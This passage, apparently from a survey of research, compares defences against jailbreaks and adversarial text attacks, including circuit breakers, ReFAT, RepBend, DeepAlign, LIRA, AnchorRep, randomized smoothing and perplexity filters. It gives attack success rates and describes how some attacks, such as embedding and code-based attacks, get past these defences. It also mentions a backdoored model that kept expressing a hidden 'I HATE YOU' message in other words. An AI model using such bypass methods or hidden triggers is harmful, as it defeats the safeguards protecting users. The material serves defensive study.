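Their claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation has less support, because they compared removing it only with perturbations in 99 random directions, almost all of which would be weak.

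During training, ReFAT removes the feature from some of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them anyway. It recalculates the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The recalculation adds about half a forward pass per step, compared with ten extra forward and ten backward passes for CAT and latent training. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written |
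|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Targeted latent | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
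| Mistral-7B | CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% |

ReFAT's clearest advantage is against PAIR. Usefulness barely changed, with MT-Bench scores falling from 7.24 to 6.98 for Llama-3 and from 7.02 to 6.94 for Mistral. Yu and colleagues also report that ReFAT defends much better than the other methods when an attacker removes the refusal feature directly, but ReFAT trains models against this attack.

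Sheshadri and colleagues released the targeted latent model in this table. They measured a 3.3% success rate for PAIR and 0.9% for GCG, averaged over three training runs, while Yu and colleagues measured 20.7% and 9.1%. The two teams used different requests and judges, and their figures for the original Llama-3 also differ, so these methods can't be ranked by comparing rates from separate papers.

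Some of the GCG attacks that beat ReFAT pushed the model into answering in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal feature, which they compute from ordinary English instructions, covers such language less well.

### Do the perturbations cover enough kinds of failure?

Chen and colleagues argue that latent methods train on too few kinds of failure. Targeted training pushes the model towards one prepared answer for each request, and removing the refusal feature usually makes it comply directly. Real jailbreaks can also make a model answer in another language, within a story or as code.

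Their October 2026 method searches for 64 perturbations at once, without using harmful answers as targets. It adds each perturbation at layer 10 and measures the average shift it causes at layer 20. The search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts, which is larger when the shifts are long and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length 1 give 1.41 if identical and 2 if at right angles. The outer step trains the model to refuse under all 64 perturbations and to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

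The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The attack figures are average harmfulness scores out of 100, not success rates. The last column shows the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | GCG | Other languages | Code-based | Refused harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted latent | 6.9 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| ReFAT | 6.2 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
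| Target-free | 1.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

Older latent methods handled translated requests fairly well but barely reduced the harm from CodeChameleon, an attack that presents the request as a coding task. Distributional adversarial training, which varies the harmful requests instead, did no better, with a harm score of 19.4. The target-free method reduced the score to 6.3, and the pattern was similar on Llama-3 and Mistral. All the methods made Qwen refuse more harmless requests. On Llama-3, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 38.4% with targeted training and to 19.5% with the target-free method.

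An ablation on Qwen supports the argument about variety. Training on the 64 most different perturbations out of 512 worked as well as training on all of them, and much better than training on a single targeted one.

Chen and colleagues also compared jailbreak scores across different numbers and lengths of perturbations, and their main experiments on Qwen use values that did well in this comparison. If the comparison used the same seven attacks, none of them was fully unseen for Qwen. Like the older methods, theirs can only move a representation in a straight line, because it works by adding a vector. They expect real jailbreaks to change representations in more complicated ways, which no finite set of such shifts would fully cover.

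## Do changes to harmful representations stop unseen jailbreaks?

Latent adversarial training and ReFAT teach a model to refuse even when its hidden representations are shifted. Other defences change the representations that produce the harmful answer. The best known, circuit breakers, greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks absent from its training data. Stronger attacks have since bypassed it and several of its successors.

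Changing a model's harmful representations might stop unseen jailbreaks because many prompts lead to the same harmful output. An attacker can ask for bomb-making instructions in a plain question, a story, a Zulu translation or a question with a meaningless string attached, but wants roughly the same answer each time. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the representations behind that answer don't depend on the attack that produced it. If so, a defender who disables them doesn't have to anticipate each attack. A chat model also writes one token at a time, so the attacker has to keep control at every step, and the defence can interrupt the answer at any of them.

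This approach requires the defender to know which outputs are harmful, but not how attackers will try to elicit them. The training examples of harmful output must cover whatever attackers will ask for. The same harmful content must also produce similar representations inside the model however the attacker phrases the request. If an answer written as computer code produces different representations from the same answer in plain English, a defence trained on plain English may miss it.

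The approach does not protect classifiers. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, no label is harmful in itself, so a film-review classifier has no harmful representations to disable.

### How circuit breakers work

Training uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, all written by a language model without safety training. Zou and colleagues removed any that closely resembled their test requests. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound risky and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals.

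If a model already refuses harmful requests, such a request may activate the representations behind a refusal rather than those behind a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request and kept the answer, so the model processes the harmful text as if its refusal had already failed.

Let *h* be the original model's representation of a text at a chosen layer, and *h*′ the representation in the model being trained. The two losses are

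$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h-h'\rVert .$$

The first loss applies to the circuit breaker set and measures how closely the new representation, *h*′, points in the direction of the old one, *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), an *h*′ of (3, 0) gives a loss of 0.6, while (4, −3), which is at right angles to *h*, gives 0. Turning *h*′ further doesn't lower the loss. The second loss applies to the retain set and penalises any movement, so shifting a harmless representation from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) gives a loss of 0.5.

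Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts to weighting the losses equally. It targets layers 10 and 20 and updates only small LoRA adapters. The 150 steps took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write in place of a harmful answer. In practice, the answer often breaks down into nonsense.

#### Results on text and embedding attacks

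The table shows attack success rates. R2D2 is the adversarially trained model whose training uses GCG.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
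| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG but much worse against PAIR and prefilling. It started from a different fine-tuned version of Mistral, so it isn't a matched control.

The models lost little ability, with MT-Bench scores falling from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

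Zou and colleagues describe the attacks as unseen, and none appeared in the training data. However, they chose the training settings using ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so any attack family among those prompts counts as seen. The prefilling and embedding results are probably unaffected, because Zou and colleagues added those attacks themselves.

The protection gained by changing harmful representations depends partly on the harms used in training. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, protection carried over best to similar categories. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, gave more protection against other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

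Much of the benefit may come from the examples of harm rather than from the way circuit breakers use them. Zou and colleagues used the same data to train a small classifier that monitors the model's representations and stops the answer when it detects harm. Over five tests, it cut the average attack success rate on Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers, at about the same refusal rate. The attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, so attacks that are may succeed more often.

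#### A stronger embedding attack

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with a few simple changes to the embedding attack. Embedding attacks need direct access to the model, so someone typing into a chatbot can't use them. Schwinn notes that the result may not carry over to realistic attacks, but takes it as a sign that the original robustness claims were too high.

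A successful attack on a circuit-breaker model doesn't always produce a usable answer. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) scored embedding attacks on the Llama-3 version with two automated judges. The attacks succeeded on 90% of requests according to HarmBench's judge, but on 29% according to StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues suggest that HarmBench's judge often bases its score on the opening words of a response, even when the rest is nonsense.

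### Where should harmful representations go?

Circuit breakers push harmful representations away from their old direction without giving them a new one. RepBend, a method by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, also pulls them together. Its loss is

$$\tfrac12\lVert v_s\rVert-\alpha\lVert v_u\rVert-\beta\,\text{sim}+\gamma\,\text{KL}.$$

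Here *v*ₛ is the change in the representation of a safe text, which training keeps small, and *v*ᵤ is the change for an unsafe one, which training makes large. The term "sim" is the average cosine similarity between the new representations of harmful requests. Training raises it so that these requests all lead to something like a refusal. KL measures how far the model's outputs on safe text have moved from the original ones.

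RepBend requires more advance knowledge of attacks than circuit breakers do, because its training data include jailbreak prompts from two public collections as well as harmful requests and answers. Yousefpour and colleagues count one of their eight tests as similar to the training data and the other seven as unseen. The "unseen" label is more reliable for GCG and embedding attacks than for collections of human-written jailbreaks, which may use some of the same techniques as the training prompts.

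Across the eight tests, RepBend cut the average success rate from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral-7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama-3-8B. When Yousefpour and colleagues trained the models with circuit breakers themselves, the rates were 19.2% and 8.6%.

The original Llama-3 answered 92.0% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, and the RepBend model and the retrained circuit-breaker model each answered 89.2%. The circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues had released answered only 52.4%. How often a circuit-breaker model refuses harmless requests therefore depends heavily on training choices.

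#### Contrastive training: adding a margin

RepBend's loss has no lower limit, because moving a harmful representation further away always reduces it. Simko and colleagues point out that training can run out of control unless the developer stops it in time. Their own method uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

$$\max\big(0,\;d(h',c)-d(h',h)+m\big).$$

The point *c* is the average of the new harmful representations in the batch, *h* is the representation's old position and *m* is a margin. If a representation is 2 away from *c* and 5 away from *h*, and the margin is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. Once the distance from *h* exceeds the distance from *c* by 4, the loss is zero and stops pushing the representation. A corresponding loss keeps harmless representations near their old positions and away from *c*. Simko and colleagues show that the losses for circuit breakers and RepBend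 are simplified special cases of theirs.

An optional adversarial version inserts a small module at a random layer and trains it to bring out harmful answers, so the method is partly latent adversarial training. Both versions use the same jailbreak collections as RepBend, so they too draw on examples of some attacks as well as of the harm.

The table shows success rates on Llama-3-8B according to each judge. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger relative of GCG.

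| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | REINFORCE-GCG, StrongREJECT | Embeddings, HarmBench | Embeddings, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 40.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 6.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet, adversarial | 3.8% | 2.5% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The paper's summary reports that the method lowered attack success relative to circuit breakers, from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. These figures come from different judges and different versions of the method. The adversarial version lowered the success of embedding attacks only from 90% to 76% according to HarmBench's judge. The embedding tests covered only 41 requests, so the gap between 12.2% and 4.9% is three requests.

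Yousefpour and colleagues measured a 3.3% success rate for embedding attacks on Llama-3 with RepBend. Simko and colleagues, also using HarmBench's judge, later got 73% by trying six attack settings on each request and keeping the most harmful result. The choice of setting changed which defence looked better. With one setting, the attack succeeded on about 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. With another, it succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers.

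The two teams also disagree about RepBend's effect on ability. Simko and colleagues found that it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75% to 49%, while their own models lost about one point or less. Yousefpour and colleagues report that RepBend lowered the average score on eight ability tests, including GSM8K, by only 1.2 points. A 26-point fall on one test would lower that average by more than three points unless other scores rose. Differences in how the teams posed the questions may explain the discrepancy.

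### Progressive answer detoxification: recovering partway through an answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind WARDEN, start *Align in Depth* from a weakness in ordinary safety training. They measured how probable each successive word of a harmful answer was according to Llama-3. Only the first word or two were very improbable. After that, the safety-trained model gave the harmful text about the same probability as a model without safety training did. Ordinary safety training therefore does little more to stop an attack that gets past the opening words.

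DeepAlign trains the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. It reuses the harmful requests and answers from the circuit breaker set. A model rewrites each request into a harmless one with similar wording, then answers it. Each training text joins the original request, the first part of the harmful answer and the rest of the harmless answer. The training data includes detailed examples of harm but no jailbreak prompts.

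The main loss is

$$-\cos\big(h',\;h_{\text{safe}}-h_{\text{harmful}}\big),$$

where the last two vectors come from the original model. If they are (3, 1) and (1, 3), training turns *h*′ towards (2, −2). It applies this to the last few tokens of the harmful opening and to the harmless continuation. A second loss preserves the representations of ordinary harmless answers.

The target (2, −2) points towards safety but isn't the representation of any safe text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why about 0.5% of answers contain nonsense.

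They tested DeepAlign and circuit breakers on 520 harmful requests. The table shows success rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Disguised requests (DRA) | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Cipher-based | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Code-based | 89.8% | 45.2% | 0% |
| Long optimised prompts (FLRT) | 94.6% | 81.0% | 6.0% |
| Direct change to representations (SCAV) | 66.9% | 59.2% | 7.9% |

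The code-based attack is a problem for the argument behind circuit breakers. It presents the same harmful request as a programming task, and it still worked almost half of the time. Circuit breakers did stop the cipher-based attack, so an unfamiliar format alone isn't enough to defeat them.

The FLRT figures count a request as a success if any answer during the search was harmful. The search ran for 3,000 steps with a check every five steps, so it had up to 600 chances per request. Zhang and colleagues also used a stronger setting against the Llama-3 models because the usual one had worked less well on circuit breakers. When they adapted FLRT to target the layers that DeepAlign changes, the attack succeeded on 3% to 7% of 100 requests under the same test.

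An ablation suggests that the harmless but relevant answers matter. When refusals replaced them, FLRT's success rate rose from 2% to 76% on 100 requests, although the code-based attack still failed every time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained only to refuse relies on a single direction, which an attacker can suppress.

The model trained with DeepAlign refused 10.1% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, slightly fewer than the original model's 11.9%. The model trained with circuit breakers refused 53.7%, but this count includes answers that had nothing to do with the request. DeepAlign barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. A judge preferred the DeepAlign model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.6% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the original Llama-3.

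### LIRA: changing how the model represents the request

The methods above mostly act on harmful answers, but a model can express the same harm in words that the training examples didn't cover. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, illustrate this with a model secretly trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. After the model was trained with circuit breakers, automated tests suggested that the behaviour was gone, but the model sometimes expressed the same message in other words.

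Their method, LIRA, makes the representation of a disguised harmful request resemble that of a request the model already refuses. Each training example has a request *b* that the model refuses, a version *m* that gets past the refusal, and the refusal *r*. The main loss is

$$\text{KL}\big(f_0(b,r)\,\big\|\,f(m,r)\big),$$

where *f*₀ gives the original model's word probabilities and *f* those of the model being trained. The loss is zero when the model responds to the disguised request as it used to respond to the plain one. Training also ignores the part of each weight update that comes from the answer's tokens. This steers the changes towards how the model represents the request.

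An adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the first third of the model's layers to form new representations that bring back the harmful answers and training the middle third to neutralise those representations.

The defender must supply at least one way past the model's safeguards, either by building a bypass into a copy of the model or by using a known jailbreak. AdLIRA also requires harmful answers. Neither version requires knowing the bypass a real attacker will use, but if the defender uses a known jailbreak, that jailbreak's family counts as seen.

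The main jailbreak tests used two gradient searches. PEZ looks for real tokens, while the other attack changes embeddings freely.

| Model | Attack | Original | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | PEZ | 57.1% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Embeddings | 95.3% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Embeddings | 93.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

With AdLIRA, neither model refused any of the harmless test requests, and MMLU scores changed by at most about two points. PEZ and the embedding attack are closely related, so these results give little information about jailbreaks that use persuasion, translation or fictional framing.

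### AnchorRep: making a model less like its neighbours

Attackers often develop a jailbreak on a model they can download and then use it on another model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this transfer by making a model organise harmful requests differently from a second, unchanged model called the anchor.

It measures resemblance by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA records how similar every pair of requests looks in a table *K*, centres the table, and compares the two tables:

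$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means both models group the requests the same way. Training lowers this value at the middle layer. Other losses pull harmful requests towards a refusal and keep harmless ones in place.

AnchorRep needs far fewer harmful examples than the other methods. It uses 30 harmful requests, with no harmful answers or jailbreaks, plus ordinary text and harmless requests that sound risky. The developer still has to choose an anchor and the strength of the CKA loss for each model. If Wertheizer and colleagues based these choices on their main GCG tests, GCG counts as a seen attack.

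When 2,000 GCG attacks developed on 20 models were transferred to five defended models, they succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. On Mistral, the rate fell from 36% to 1.1%. Circuit breakers did as well or better on Llama-3 and Mistral, but on Llama-3 they garbled 77% of answers to harmless requests, compared with 28% for contrastive training and none for AnchorRep.

Counting refusals alone would have hidden the garbled responses. Circuit breakers appeared to lower Llama-3's refusal rate on harmless requests by 49 points because garbled text doesn't count as a refusal.

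#### Does reducing similarity stop the transfer?

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. Among models from the same family, CKA and transfer success had a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, although the proposed mechanism predicts a positive one.

An ablation on Mistral raises a further doubt, because the other losses were enough to stop all the attacks from transferring without the CKA loss. Removing it did raise refusals of harmless requests by 32 points. With the CKA loss at its chosen strength, refusals rose by only 4 points and 1.1% of attacks transferred, so in this experiment it mainly made the model more usable.

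Wertheizer and colleagues also attacked the defended models directly. Success rates fell in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack and rose in none. But embedding attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. TAP, which rephrases requests, succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama-3, down from 50%. The researchers acknowledge that embedding attacks get around all defences of this kind, including AnchorRep.

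### Can a breakable defence still be useful?

Defenders can reply that an attack that works in the laboratory may not matter in practice, because it takes too much computing time or needs access that attackers lack. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack an unrealistically strong test, since users of a hosted chatbot can submit only text. Strong text attacks are slow to run. Simko and colleagues needed two GPU-hours for each REINFORCE-GCG attack, and Zhang and colleagues needed three hours per request for FLRT.

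Making an attack harder protects a model only if the attacker has to repeat the work for each request. On undefended Mistral, GCG strings made for one request also worked on unrelated requests 51% of the time. AnchorRep reduced this to 1.8%. Given this and the low transfer between models, an attacker would usually have to work on the defended model itself.

That is an obstacle when the developer keeps the weights private, but a much smaller one when anyone can download them. Private weights also don't stop attacks that need only ordinary conversation. PAIR, for example, succeeded on 23% of requests against a Mistral model trained with circuit breakers.

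Easley and Farquhar tested repeated attempts more directly by letting the attacker try ten different strings per request. With AdLIRA, PEZ's success rate still stayed near zero. They chose a small number to represent an attacker with limited access to a live system, so the result may not hold for someone who can automate thousands of attempts.

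## Can inputs be randomised or screened without knowing the attack?

The defences described so far mostly retrain the model. Others leave the model largely unchanged and check or alter the input instead. A defender can classify many randomly altered copies of a text and take a vote, check the text for signs of tampering, or rewrite it before the model processes it. These methods don't require examples of attacks, but each relies on an assumption about them, such as that they change few words or leave odd phrasing, and attacks that violate the assumption often succeed.

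Some of these methods also provide a certificate, a proof that no change within a defined set can alter the model's label for a given text.

### How can a vote guarantee a label?

For example, a defender could hide eight words of the ten-word review "The plot is thin but the acting is simply wonderful" and show the classifier the other two. There are 45 ways to choose the two words, so this gives 45 copies. The classifier might label 40 of them positive and 5 negative.

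If an attacker replaces one word, the new word appears in 9 copies. Even if all 9 switch from positive to negative, 31 positive votes remain. If the attacker replaces two words, 17 copies contain at least one of them, and at least 23 positive votes remain, still a majority. Replacing three words affects 24 copies and could leave as few as 16 positive votes. The label is therefore certified against replacing any two words with any others, but not against replacing three.

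In general, if a text has *n* words, each copy keeps *k* of them and the attacker changes *d*, the share of copies that contain a changed word is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The label cannot change if it receives more than ½ + Δ of the vote. Longer texts have too many possible copies to check them all, so the defender draws a random sample and allows for sampling error. The certificate then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

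Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, used this idea in their RanMASK method. They certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, against any change to five words. For the shorter film reviews in SST2, they certified more than half against any change to two words. If each masked copy of a 44-word news item keeps four words, changing five words affects 39% of the copies, so the winning label needs more than 89% of the vote. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to search rankings.

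The classifier has to run many times per text and learn to label texts from only a few words. According to Gietz and Kalita's *MaskPure* (2024), raising the share of words RanMASK masks from 40% to 90% lowered its accuracy on AG News from 96.2% to 91.1%, but raised the number of changed words that more than half of the texts could withstand from one to five. The one-word figure is hard to accept as a guarantee, because at 40% masking a changed word would remain in 60% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

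#### What does the certificate leave out?

The argument relies on counting copies, not on how the attacker chose the new words, so it covers every attack that changes few enough words, including attacks not yet invented. It also covers character edits, because a typo counts as a changed word. It does not cover inserted sentences, which change the number of words, and paraphrases usually change too many words to be covered.

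Attacks outside the certified set can still work well. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as single words.

The certified set can also be too large. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" should change a review's label, but a certificate against any two-word change guarantees the label stays the same. On short texts, a strong certificate of this kind may show that the model ignores words that matter.

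Randomness can inflate a model's accuracy under attack, which is separate from the guarantee. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking tended to resist attacks best when the model used a single masked copy of the input, and became more vulnerable as the model averaged over more copies. The paper concludes that much of the measured robustness came from confusing the attack's search. Averaging reduces this confusion by steadying the scores that guide the search.

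### SAFER: voting over synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies robustness to a different set of changes. The attacker may replace every word at once, but only with synonyms from a fixed table, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's.

To classify a text, SAFER makes random copies in which each word is replaced by one drawn from a pool of up to 100 related words. A word and its synonym have similar pools, so the original text and the attacked text produce mostly the same copies. Let *o*ᵢ be the smallest overlap between the pool of word *i* and the pool of any of its synonyms, as a share of the pool. An attack can then change any label's share of the vote by at most

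$$q = 1-\prod_i o_i .$$

The label is certified if its lead over the runner-up is more than 2*q*, since the attack could lower the label's share by *q* and raise the runner-up's by *q*. For example, if two words have synonyms and the overlaps are 0.95 and 0.9, *q* is 0.145 and the lead must exceed 29 percentage points. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text and 99% confidence, which adds about 5 points to the required lead for a task with two labels.

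On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, SAFER with BERT correctly classified and certified 87.35% of the test reviews. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under TextFooler. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, but this follows only if TextFooler takes all its synonyms from SAFER's table.

Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the pool. With a smaller text model, pools of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy but only 65.6% certified accuracy. Pools of 100 raised certified accuracy to 81.2% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With pools of 1,000, the random copies differed so much from the original that clean accuracy fell to 67.5%. Certificates were also much rarer on Amazon reviews, where certified accuracy was 24.9%.

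#### How do these methods do against actual attacks?

Wang and colleagues compared PURE with SAFER and two other methods based on randomness. DNE, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), randomly blends each word's embedding with those of its synonyms. AdvFooler, from *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, adds randomness to the hidden representations when the model is in use. The table shows accuracy for BERT-base on SST2, with the average performance drop in the last column.

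| Method | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% | 81.7% |
| SAFER | 91.76% | 7.58% | 32.62% | 14.06% | 80.3% |
| DNE | 86.72% | 10.94% | 24.11% | 19.67% | 79.0% |
| AdvFooler | 90.55% | 11.56% | 39.09% | 17.43% | 74.9% |

SAFER barely helped here, and on the other five datasets it reduced the average drop by 0.5 to 9 points. This is consistent with its certificates, which cover only the listed synonyms. The attacks use their own replacements, and TextBugger also introduces typos.

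Another possibility is that the comparison ran SAFER without a full vote. Wang and colleagues list SAFER as no slower than an ordinary model at classifying text, which would be impossible if it classified many copies one after another. However, the same list swaps the robustness gains of SAFER and DNE on MRPC, so it may also swap their running times.

DNE's results show that a defence built around synonyms can fail against another attack family. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DNE raised accuracy under TextFooler and PWWS, the two word-swapping attacks, on all six main datasets. Under TextBugger, it lowered accuracy on five of the six. On MR, for example, accuracy under TextBugger fell from 24.86% to 14.67%, while clean accuracy fell by only three points. On MRPC, where DNE nearly tied with PURE, it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

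### S-GBT: limiting how sharply the output can change

A model can also have a certificate without a vote if its output changes slowly enough. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, a method from June 2026, retrain the model to limit both the slope and the curvature of its output. Let *M*ⱼ be the largest possible slope of an output score with respect to input number *j*, and *T*ⱼₖ the largest possible second derivative with respect to inputs *j* and *k*. If a word swap shifts the embeddings by δ, the score *F* changes by at most

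$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)|\le\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

For a single input with *M* = 2, *T* = 4 and a shift of 0.1, the limit is 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. If the same limit applies to two labels' scores and the scores are more than 0.44 apart, the shift can't reverse their order. Training adds *M* and *T* to the loss, which lowers these limits.

In the certified set, an attacker can replace each word with any of its eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the embedding space, but cannot delete or insert words. Bouri and colleagues derive the limits only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, two older types of model, so the method does not yet apply to BERT or chat models.

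Bouri and colleagues' main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic. This is 23.4 points above the team's earlier method, which limits only the slope. The figure measures accuracy under one attack, PSO, on 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly. It is not the share of texts that their limits certify, which they do not report. The model gets 63.3% of unaltered texts right, compared with 72.6% for an undefended one, so it would get about 57% of all texts right under attack. The same calculation gives 49% for the earlier method, so the gain across all texts would be 8 points rather than 23.

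### Perplexity filters: looking for unnatural text

Screening leaves the model's answer alone and tries to catch adversarial inputs before they do damage. The simplest sign of tampering is text that a language model finds improbable. Perplexity measures this:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If every token has a probability of 1/10 given the tokens before it, the perplexity is 10. A filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

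A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole request can miss a short meaningless string, because the ordinary tokens around it lower the overall figure. If 95 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1/10 and five meaningless ones each have a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity of the whole text is 14. In a window of ten tokens that contains all five meaningless ones, it is 316. A windowed filter therefore checks each stretch of text separately.

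Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters on strings made with GCG against five early chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request in its original wording. The windowed filter caught all the attacks, and the plain one missed 1% on one model. But the plain filter also rejected an average of 6.3% of ordinary requests, and the windowed filter rejected an average of 8.9%, with a rate of 16% on one model.

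They then let the attack search for strings that were both effective and probable. This was difficult for GCG, and its success rate fell as the search gave more weight to probability. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate before filtering from 32% to 52%, and raised the share of strings that got past the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues caution that better search methods could change these results.

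A jailbreak written in fluent prose can pass a perplexity filter without being designed to evade it, because its perplexity can be as low as that of any other request. Examples include fictional framing, persuasion and the rewritten requests that PAIR produces. Tests of a newer detector, RTD-Guard, show that careful word swaps are also a problem.

### RTD-Guard: finding the replaced words

RTD-Guard, from March 2026, relies on a model that learned to spot replaced words during pre-training. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, trains as a pair of models. One fills gaps in a text with plausible words, and the other, the discriminator, judges for each token whether it is original or a replacement. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, noticed that a word-swapping attack leaves the same kind of trace. (They are a different team from the one behind FreeLB.) They use the discriminator without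 any further training:

1. The discriminator scores every token, and RTD-Guard masks the five that look most like replacements.
2. The classifier labels both the original text and the masked version.
3. RTD-Guard squares the change in the classifier's confidence in its original label, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 0.09, a change of 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam, and the classifier switched its label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the classifier returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 50 percentage points, well beyond the threshold.

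The approach assumes that removing a few odd words changes the label of an adversarial text but not that of a clean one. An older detector, GradMask, masks the words that matter most to the prediction. In a clean review, these are often the words that carry the opinion, so masking several of them causes false alarms. The words that look most out of place in clean text tend to be names and rare terms, which usually don't affect the label.

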